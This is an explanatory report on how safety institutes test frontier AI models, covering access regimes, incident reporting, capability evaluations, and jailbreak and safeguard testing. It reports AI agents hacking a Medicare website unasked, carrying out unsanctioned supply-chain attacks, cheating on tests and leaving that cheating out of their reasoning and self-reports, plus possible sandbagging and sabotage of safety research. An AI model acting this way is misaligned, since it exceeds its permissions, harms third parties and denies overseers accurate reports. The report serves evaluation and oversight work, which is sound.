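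Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told his followers that secret, voluntary rules could not govern such an important technology. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models from companies that took part, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy favours the large companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants to put a civilian agency in charge, so that Congress and the public can question it.

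The most serious objection is that the scheme is not really voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It objected to making such a process "the long-term default", as RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. A company that had seen Anthropic's models taken off the market would be unlikely to treat the next request as optional.

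Outsiders have tried repeatedly to get the framework published:

- Protect Democracy sued on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, the American law on access to government records. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argued that the public needed to know how officials decide which models to approve.
- The following week, more than two dozen organisations from left and right asked the White House to release the text, as Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported.
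- In mid-September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything.
- On 30 October the government refused to release any of another 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July.

The list of withheld records includes 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were approving partners five weeks before the framework was finished.

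Secrecy seems justified for the benchmark and probably for the partners' names. But an attacker seems unlikely to benefit from knowing how long a review lasts, which office makes the decision or how a company can contest it. Those rules also matter to allies. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments, and AISI's access to American models depends on the answer.

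### Compulsory access in the European Union

Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act give the EU AI Office the power to obtain information and models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these articles since 2 August 2026.

Article 91 lets the Commission require a company to hand over the technical documentation that the Act already obliges it to keep, and any other information needed to check that it is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. Before making a formal request, the Office can talk to the company in what the Act calls a "structured dialogue". A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

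Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the tests.

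These powers cover more levels of access than the voluntary agreements, but legal procedure makes them slower to use. The Act gives the Office no fixed testing period before a launch, but it does give some early warning. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and this can happen well before release. Companies that signed the Code of Practice also send the Office a report on each model's risks around the time they put it on the market.

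The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so lawyers could argue for a long time over whether the Office may inspect a model that a company uses only internally.

Compulsory powers probably have most of their effect without being formally used. A developer that knows the Office can demand a version of a model with weaker safeguards has a reason to provide one when asked informally. The Office still needs staff who know which version to ask for and can tell whether they have received it.

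### Reporting incidents

Incident reports add to testing by recording what a model has done in use. The incident involving an OpenAI agent in Australia is a useful test of reporting because the government has published the correspondence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the sequence of events.

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian health agency, it hacked a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, its security team emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from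 the public.

Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public the following week. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quoted him as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might have been compromised.

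The news therefore took 92 days to reach the Australian body with the most relevant expertise. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least 29 more passed before it told anyone in Australia. The news took the remaining nine days to move through the Australian government.

A legal deadline would have shortened only the middle delay. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If Australia had had the same rule and OpenAI had met it, the institute could have learned of the breach after about 68 days instead of 92. The rule would have applied only if the breach counted as serious, which is doubtful if the agent saw no patient records.

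To shorten the longest delay, companies would have to monitor their agents as they run instead of reviewing old logs. Governments could cheaply remove most of the last delay by giving AI developers a single, staffed contact point and sending every report to the safety institute the same day.

After a series of such incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, argued that voluntary reports were insufficient and called for mandatory reporting with powers to investigate. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation in 2027. The main risk of mandatory reporting is that it could discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found this breach by searching its own records, and a law that punished every discovery would make such searches less attractive. Legislators could address this risk by punishing late reports much more heavily than the incidents, and by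 requiring companies to keep and review their agents' logs.

### What a late start costs

The hospital programme described earlier shows how much depends on when access begins. Suppose one team does the jobs one at a time and must report before the model's release. The figures below are invented, but the proportions are plausible.

| Work | 30 days' access | 14 days' access | 5 days' access |
|---|---|---|---|
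| Connect the model and check the test settings | 3 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| Run short automated tests, such as ExploitBench | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Run the simulated hospital network | 7 days, 30 attempts | 4 days, 10 attempts | Dropped |
| Read the logs of the attempts | 4 days | 2 days | Dropped |
| Check the public version's safeguards | 6 days | Dropped | Dropped |
| Retest after the developer's repairs | 5 days | Dropped | Dropped |
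| Write the report and brief ministers | 3 days | 3 days | 1 day |

Even 30 days is too short for the novice trial, because staff have to recruit and train the participants. They would have to start the trial with an earlier version of the model or finish it after release.

With 14 days, the team can still estimate what the model can do, though ten attempts are much more likely than 30 to miss an occasional success. But the team has to drop the safeguard check, and safeguards are what the developer could most easily fix before launch. If staff already had good results from an early version, they would do better to shorten the capability tests and keep the safeguard check.

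In five days, testers can do little more than produce a score, and a rushed set-up makes even that score unreliable. Japan's institute first got a score for GLM-5.3 that was far too low, but it had time to find the faulty settings that caused it. A team with a deadline the next morning might have reported that score.

More staff would let a safety body test capabilities and safeguards at the same time, but they could not retest a repair that the developer has not yet made. Access in two stages would help more. Staff could build and adjust their tests on an early version and keep the final 30 days for the nearly finished model, so a safety body negotiating an agreement should ask for access to both versions.

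## Testing a model's capabilities and behaviour

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. Most results that safety bodies publish come from these tests. Testers have less experience with behaviour evaluations, which measure what a model does when nobody has told it to do anything harmful.

### An evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation begins with a question narrow enough to test, such as "Can the model take over a simulated hospital network from one stolen login, with no human help?" "Could this model endanger hospitals?" is too broad. The narrower question specifies the starting point, the goal and the amount of help, and changing any of them could change the answer.

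Staff then choose the tasks. Public tasks are cheap and let outsiders check the result, but their solutions often end up in models' training data. Outsiders have to trust the tester's description of private tasks. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to avoid helping attackers. The tasks also need to vary in difficulty, because testers cannot compare models using tasks that every model passes or every model fails.

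A model's test score means little without a human baseline. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two private sets of open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. Experts, most with PhDs, scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By then the best models had beaten the experts by up to 60 per cent, which in biology means a score of about 61 per cent. Without the baseline, a reader might think that score was mediocre.

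The next step is elicitation, the search for the prompts, tools, computing budget and settings that bring out a model's full ability. A model that works as an agent also needs a scaffold, the software that lets it run programs, keep notes and split up a long job. According to AISI, in late 2024 the best scaffolds from outside developers raised success on a public set of software engineering tasks by almost 40 per cent over the best model in a basic scaffold. Testers should tune the set-up on practice tasks and freeze it before starting the real ones. Otherwise they fit the set-up to the test, and the score overstates how well the model would do on other tasks.

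Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task, usually five or ten times at AISI.

Scoring is simple when a task has one right answer that a computer can check. Free-text answers need a grader, either a human expert or a second model with a marking scheme.

Staff then read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and each tool it used. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of printed pages long. The review found refusals and faulty tools, which scores record only as failures. Nobody can closely read thousands of transcripts that long, so AISI has published software, including a tool called Transect, that helps evaluators find passages worth checking.

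The final report should state how uncertain the score is and describe the set-up in enough detail for another team to repeat the test. CAISI's predecessor, US AISI, tested OpenAI's o1 model jointly with AISI, and the report (US AISI, 2024) is a good example. It has separate headings for the agent's design, the number and cost of attempts, the sampling settings and the method of transcript review. NIST has since released draft guidance on such practices for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

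### What each format can show

Question sets are the quickest format. Testers can put hundreds of questions to a new model in an afternoon and compare its score with every earlier model's. But the score measures knowledge, and a model that knows how an experiment works may still be little help to someone whose experiment keeps failing.

AISI's long-form tasks come closer to real work. In one type, the model writes a complete laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. A language model marks the protocol from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means it lacks at least one essential part. AISI had some of the protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that high marks went to instructions that worked. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. Longer tasks also expose weaknesses that short ones miss. When asked to design plasmids, which are rings of DNA used in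 genetic engineering, models could find the right sequences in online databases but often failed to join them in the right order.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a string of text, called the flag, in a computer system with a security flaw. The model has to exploit the flaw to read the flag. Scoring is automatic and takes few resources, and each exercise isolates one skill, such as attacking a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. A real intrusion requires many of these skills in sequence, as well as a plan that still works after mistakes.

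Cyber ranges such as The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated corporate network described earlier, test the whole sequence. They are costly to build, and AISI had only two in May 2026, so a result may depend heavily on the quirks of one network. If a model gets stuck early, testers also learn nothing about its skill at the later steps.

Unlike these formats, an uplift trial involves a human attacker. Testers randomly assign people to two groups, give one group the model and the other only the internet, and compare the results. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for producing live virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with frontier models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

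The figure of 4.7 compares the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and not the number of people who succeeded. If 10 per cent of people would succeed with the internet alone, the odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 4.7 raises the success rate to 34 per cent. A starting rate of 50 per cent would rise to 82 per cent. Policymakers usually need to know how many more people could do the task, which depends on the starting rate as well as the ratio. The participants also only had to write instructions, and carrying them out takes manual skill and equipment that a chatbot cannot supply.

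Uplift trials need a lot of people. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 34 per cent, testers need about 46 participants in each group. For a rise from 10 to 15 per cent, they need nearly 700 in each group. A trial with 50 people in each group could easily miss an effect that would matter a great deal if thousands of people had the same model.

Trial results also go out of date quickly. By the time staff have recruited participants and analysed the results, the developer may have released a better model. It is also harder to keep the comparison group from using AI now that ordinary search engines supply AI-written answers and participants can open a chatbot on their phones. People get better at using AI each year, so a trial of novices last year is a poor guide to how novices would perform now.

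CAISSI has begun to write guidance on these trials. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft, SP 2400-801, on 24 November, and the public can comment until 22 February 2027. A common method would be especially valuable because few organisations can afford to repeat a trial and most readers will have to rely on a single result.

### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

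Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests of the model on capture-the-flag exercises at four levels of difficulty and on both cyber ranges. On the two harder levels, the model had five attempts at each exercise and could use up to 50 million tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. It solved the expert-level exercises 73 per cent of the time. No model had solved any of them before April 2025.

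Staff gave the model ten attempts at The Last Ones, each of up to 100 million tokens. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no earlier model had done, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos Preview did not complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the equipment, so the test hardly measured its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the model was bad at such attacks.

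AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, a later snapshot of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics had cited GPT-5.5's similar scores on a range of cyber benchmarks as a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was exceptional. The similarity could equally mean that two companies had reached a dangerous level at about the same time.

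AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it was given access. AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-protected target, because neither range has active defenders. It is now building ranges with monitoring and live incident response. These are overdue, because by July the best closed models were completing The Last Ones in most of their attempts, and AISI can't use a test that models nearly always pass to tell which of them is more dangerous.

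### How much ten runs can prove

Suppose a model's true chance of completing a task is *p*. The probability that it fails *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see nothing but failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a streak less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they cannot rule out is therefore

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

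For ten failures the limit is about 26 per cent, and for 100 failures about 3 per cent. For larger numbers of failures, *n*, it is approximately 3/*n*. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, testers need 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $25,000 at the $85 per long run that AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

An attacker can also try repeatedly. If the true rate is at the 3 per cent limit, someone who tries 100 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. So 100 clean runs are reassuring if an attacker gets only one try, for example because a failure would set off an alarm, but much less so if the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

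The small number of runs also makes it hard to rank models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos checkpoint were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of three or more successes would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. Counting the steps a model completes, as AISI also does, gives more information per run, because a run that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 5.

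All these figures assume independent runs, and a fault in the test breaks that assumption. Japan's institute at first scored GLM-5.3 far too low because of settings that affected most of the tasks. Another thousand runs with the same settings would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the score.

Repeating tasks also cannot replace adding new ones. If a model always solves five of a test's ten tasks and never solves the other five, running each task ten times gives 50 successes in 100. The usual formula then puts the model's success rate between about 40 and 60 per cent. That range is right if evaluators only want to know about these ten tasks. If the tasks represent a wider class of problems, the evidence is five successes in ten, and the range is 19 to 81 per cent. NIST has used results from 22 language models to test statistical models that handle this distinction.

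Testers with a fixed budget should usually add tasks before adding repeat runs of the same tasks. The exception is when they are looking for a rare but serious success on one important task. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate has settled.

### How fast cyber ability is growing

AISI tracks progress by measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a chosen reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Staff estimate how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then find the length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

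In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The revision raised the implied growth from a factor of 2.8 a year to a factor of 5.9.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether their results reflected a faster trend or a single jump. The 4.7-month figure looks fairly robust. Leaving out any one model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar 4.2 months using software tasks from METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

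The scale is much less reliable at the top. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people had tried them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

### Computing limits

The test behind those horizons also held the models back, because AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. AISI has explained that such limits used to do little harm, because earlier models soon got stuck and extra computing mostly added cost. Recent models keep making progress for much longer.

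AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, measured how token limits affect models' results. On its short cyber exercises, models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on public software engineering tests by about 25 per cent. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones.

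Longer tasks need more tokens, roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are usually the ones a safety body worries about most. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon of the leading models went from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate may be unreliable because it exceeds the longest exercise in AISI's May set, which would have taken an expert 12 hours.

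The limit also made progress look slower, because newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones. For models from the past year, AISI found a growth trend about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold a year instead of sixfold. This conversion is rough because the two estimates cover different periods, but it suggests that ministers who plan around 4.7 months could underestimate the pace of progress.

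More computing does not help on every test. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test.

AISI now runs frontier models at several token budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The right budget also depends on the attacker. A criminal gang could afford a 100-million-token run, so a test meant to cover gangs should use at least that many tokens. Also testing at the old limit costs little and allows comparison with earlier models.

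### Cheating and faulty graders

A model can also score too high. An agent on a capture-the-flag exercise might find the flag in a file that the testers left exposed, or look up someone else's solution online. AISI calls it cheating when a model takes actions outside the scope of the task. In July 2026, it reported that every model it had checked had tried to cheat.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often models cheated in AISI's cyber tests without being prompted to. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6, GPT-5.5 in 11.4, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 and Mythos Preview in 7.8. With 475 runs, the true rate for GPT-5.4 is probably between about 11 and 17 per cent. If AISI ran the other models about as many times, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the gap between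 GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated.

Testers cannot reliably detect cheating by asking the model about it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when testers asked afterwards, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The models also often left the cheating out of their written reasoning, so staff who search only the reasoning will miss cases.

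American testers have had the same trouble. Hamin and Edelman wrote in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, for CAISI (now CAISSI), that AI agents can use their tools to cheat. An agent that can write and run code, or reach the internet, can pass a test in many ways the tester never considered. NIST says tasks and scoring rules therefore have to capture what the tester meant and withstand attempts to game them. The centre also built a tool to search the transcripts of its past evaluations for cheating, which NIST describes as part of its effort to improve them. Rechecking old results matters because a safety body may already have briefed ministers on a score that was wrong.

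Once staff have found the cheating, they must decide how to count it. Suppose a model passes 60 runs out of 100 but cheated in 12 of the 60. The raw score is 60 per cent. Counting the 12 as failures lowers it to 48 per cent, and excluding them gives 55 per cent. No single choice is right for every purpose. Copying a published answer shows no hacking skill, so counting it as a pass would overstate the danger. But a model that breaks into the scoring server to get the answer has shown hacking skill, though not the skill the task was meant to measure. Reports should give both the raw and corrected scores and describe the worst cases.

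Automatic graders add their own errors. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 per cent of runs, and a grader recognises 95 per cent of the successes but also passes 5 per cent of the failures. The reported score will be about 7 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of the passes will be false. The same grader would distort the score very little on a task that models solve half the time. Its mistakes matter most when successes on dangerous tasks are rare, and these are few enough for a human expert to check every one. AISI has developed a statistical framework for measuring how reliable such graders are.

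### Models that hold back or recognise a test

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A developer could train a model to do it, or a model could do it without instruction if a low score helped it reach some goal. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when testers told them to, but as of December 2025 it had seen no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously.

That finding was reassuring but hard to rely on, because skilled sandbagging looks like inability. In 2025, AISI tried to measure how well testers can tell the difference by running an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that hide an ability and another team tries to identify them. AISI used the game to compare ten detection methods. The first team knows which models are sandbagging, whereas nobody knows this about a new model from a developer. However, a model made to sandbag may behave differently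 from one that learned to do so by itself.

This problem can arise even when a model hides nothing, because it may behave better when its surroundings look like a test. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can work out that it is inside a government testing laboratory could, in principle, adjust its behaviour, though AISI's experiment did not show that any model does so.

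A model's recognition that it is being tested probably distorts behaviour tests more than capability tests. To measure the most a model can do, testers tell it to try its hardest, and a model that complies gets the same score whether or not it knows the scenario is fake. But the result of a test of how a model behaves unobserved depends on the model treating the situation as real.

### What models do unasked

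A model that can break into a network may do so only when told to, or it may do so without being told because that looks like the quickest way to finish an innocent job. Mythos Preview's results on the ranges show only what it can do, because AISI explicitly told it to attack.

In a behaviour test, testers give the model an ordinary assignment, leave open a harmful way to complete it, and watch what the model does. They must not hint that the harmful way is welcome, or they will be measuring obedience. They also have to make the harmless way possible but inconvenient, because they learn little about a model's preferences if it has no other option.

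In September 2026 AISI published simulations of this kind in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other people rely on, so that the damage spreads to them. AISI already had a reason to look for this behaviour, because Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during one of its cyber tests in July.

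The comparison is evidence that newer models are not automatically better behaved, but it is harder to tell whether GPT-6 Astra is more inclined to attack or just more able. Suppose an older model succeeds in 20 per cent of such attacks when told to try, and carries one out unasked in 2 per cent of runs. For a newer model, the figures are 80 per cent and 6 per cent. The newer model causes three times as many incidents, but it attacks slightly less often relative to its ability. A company deciding whether to release the newer model should care mostly about the incidents. Researchers trying to fix its training need to know the cause, so they would want both the success rate and the rate of unasked attacks.

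A simulation also cannot show how often a model will do this in ordinary use, because testers design the scenario to elicit the behaviour. Ordinary use also involves so many runs that even rare harmful acts add up. When OpenAI looked for incidents after the fact, it reviewed billions of agent runs. At one harmful act per million runs, a billion runs would produce about a thousand. By the arithmetic above, testers would need about 3 million clean runs to rule out a rate of one in a million, and each run would have to resemble real work. Behaviour tests are therefore good for finding problems and comparing models, but logs of actual use are better for measuring how often something happens.

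Sabotage of safety research is even harder to test for. If a developer used a model to study the safety of its successors, and the model quietly spoiled an experiment or left out an unfavourable result, people might approve a dangerous system on false evidence. In April 2026 AISI published an update on its method for evaluating whether frontier models would sabotage safety research.

Sabotage and incompetence can produce the same broken code. A sensible control is to give the model equally hard research tasks unrelated to safety. If it completes 90 per cent of those but only 70 per cent of the safety tasks, sabotage could explain the gap, but so could refusals or a mistake in matching the difficulty, just as easily. Transcripts help to separate these explanations, although AISI's work on cheating shows that a model's written reasoning may omit the evidence staff are looking for.

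AISI has also begun to study how a model's surroundings affect whether it acts against its user's intentions. Knowing which features cause bad behaviour would help developers and companies much more than knowing only how often it happens. If a particular feature, such as an impossible deadline, turned out to cause most of it, developers could train models not to misbehave in response, and companies could avoid that feature.

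### Why a good result is not proof of safety

One genuine success in a capability test proves that a model can do the task, but a failure does not prove that it can't, because more tokens, a better scaffold or a better prompt might have changed the result.

The model may also change. In AISI's first tests, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but a newer checkpoint with the same name succeeded in three of ten attempts. The first result was out of date within weeks. A test report should therefore identify the exact version tested, and a developer that later changes the model should not keep citing the old score.

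A low score can still support a decision if someone explains how it bears on safety. In 2024 AISI published a template for an "inability" argument, which forms part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The developer has to argue that the tasks cover the ways the model could help an attacker, that the testers pushed the model hard enough, and that its scores fall short of what an attack would need. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately. For instance, if the tests had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the claim that the testers pushed the model hard enough would now look weak.

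This argument no longer works for the strongest models when the risk is cyberattack. A developer cannot plausibly claim that a model which takes over both of AISI's cyber ranges lacks the ability to attack a weakly defended network, so the developer has to show that safeguards will stop people from using that ability.

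## Testing safeguards and developing better ones

A safeguard evaluation measures how hard it is to make a model do something its developer has forbidden. Capability tests have already shown that the model could help someone cause harm, so the testers want to find out who could get that help and how much effort it would take. They report the weaknesses to the developer, who can fix them before criminals find them. For a body without legal powers, this is the most direct way to reduce risk.

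### How testers organise the work

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends five steps. For a developer worried about attacks on hospitals, they could look like this:

1. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, and against whom. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" is a rule for customers. A requirement would be "A criminal with ordinary computer skills and a paid account must not be able to get working attack code from the model."
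2. The developer lists its planned safeguards. Refusals and filters stop users from getting harmful help, identity checks keep some attackers from opening an account, and a repair process keeps the other measures working as attackers learn.
3. The developer gathers evidence. Experts pose as attackers, which is called red-teaming, and staff run stored sets of harmful requests and automated attacks. Outsiders either do some of this testing or check the results.
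4. The developer plans when to test again, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards.
5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and writes down why. AISI recommends showing this reasoning to outside critics and publishing a version without the sensitive details.

The result depends largely on which attacker is chosen in the first step. A filter that stops a casual, unskilled attacker may delay a foreign intelligence service by only a few hours, so calling a safeguard "robust" means little unless the developer specifies the attacker.

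Testers should also measure how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million biology questions a day, and ten of those questions are malicious. A filter that catches nine of the ten but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest will turn away about 10,000 harmless questions a day. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. This is probably one reason developers defend their models better against biological misuse than against most other kinds.

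The last step is the weak point because the developer judges itself without an agreed pass mark. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the AI policy research group GovAI, found no accepted way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across companies.

### Turning test results into a decision

In May 2025, AISI worked with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT to publish an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how a developer could use red-teaming results to decide whether to release a model.

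The developer first estimates how much effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguards. Testing all the safeguards together is often impractical, so testers may attack each one separately and combine the results. They need to account for overlap when they do this, because the same requests may defeat more than one safeguard. For example, if a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and a filter catches 90 per cent of harmful answers, 1 per cent of requests get through both if the two fail independently, but 10 per cent get through if the same requests defeat both.

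The developer then puts the estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much misuse the delay would prevent. In an invented example, 1,000 people a year want a model's help to attack a hospital, and full access would raise each person's chance of success by 3 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model would cause 30 extra attacks a year. If getting past the safeguards takes 40 hours and only 5 per cent of these people persist that long, the model would cause 1.5 extra attacks a year. A developer that had set its limit at two a year could release the model.

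The developer keeps updating the calculation after release. If someone publishes a method that cuts the 40 hours to two, and 40 per cent of attackers will persist for two hours, the expected number rises to 12. The developer would then have to improve the safeguards or restrict the model. AISI suggests testing continuously, or rewarding people who report weaknesses, to spot such a change quickly.

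The structure makes it easy to see that the most important number here is how long would-be attackers persist. Nobody has good data on it, and the other numbers are better supported. If 10 per cent last 40 hours instead of 5, the model causes three extra attacks and fails the test. A safety case of this kind is therefore better for finding the assumption that needs more research than for producing a trustworthy count of attacks.

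### What red teams have found

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Some systems had become much harder to break. AISI compared the defences against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first and more than seven hours to defeat the second. The comparison covers only two systems, and AISI found others of about the same age that could be defeated with basic, widely known methods. Defences outside biology were usually weaker.

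More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into it. This is encouraging for a safety body because developers can choose to do more of that work.

The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may soon be a poor measure of how well it protects. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers build similar tools, they could use computing time alone to get past a defence that takes a human expert a working day to break.

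AISI also attacks safeguards meant to catch a model that misbehaves on its own. In July 2026 it described its tests of the monitors that AI companies use to watch their internal agents.

### From a private report to a retest

AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 shows how test findings lead to fixes. In May AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse that OpenAI was preparing for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the arrangement, in which the company supplied unreleased prototypes, model versions with some protections removed, and its internal rules on what counted as misuse.

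When AISI's testers found a weakness, they reported it to OpenAI, whose staff assessed it and changed the system. The testers then attacked the new version. The two teams met about once a week until August and worked through more than a dozen detailed reports. Some reports led OpenAI to make engineering changes, some to enforce existing rules better, and others to retrain its classifiers, the models that look for harmful content. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they exposed faults in how OpenAI had configured it.

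AISI's experts could still find universal jailbreaks at the end, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many of OpenAI's alarms. OpenAI can ban users who set off these alarms. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a ban, someone who needs ten attempts has an 82 per cent chance of finishing (0.98¹⁰). Someone who needs 300 attempts has a chance of about 0.2 per cent, unless a banned user can easily come back under another name.

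OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers, who also knew things about the safeguards that no outsider would. Some of the weaknesses they found would therefore have been much harder for a criminal to find. But insider knowledge makes a failed attack more reassuring, because even well-informed experts could not get past the safeguards.

The American centre, then called CAISI, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, they could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's staff at first thought that attackers could not exploit the flaws, but then built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

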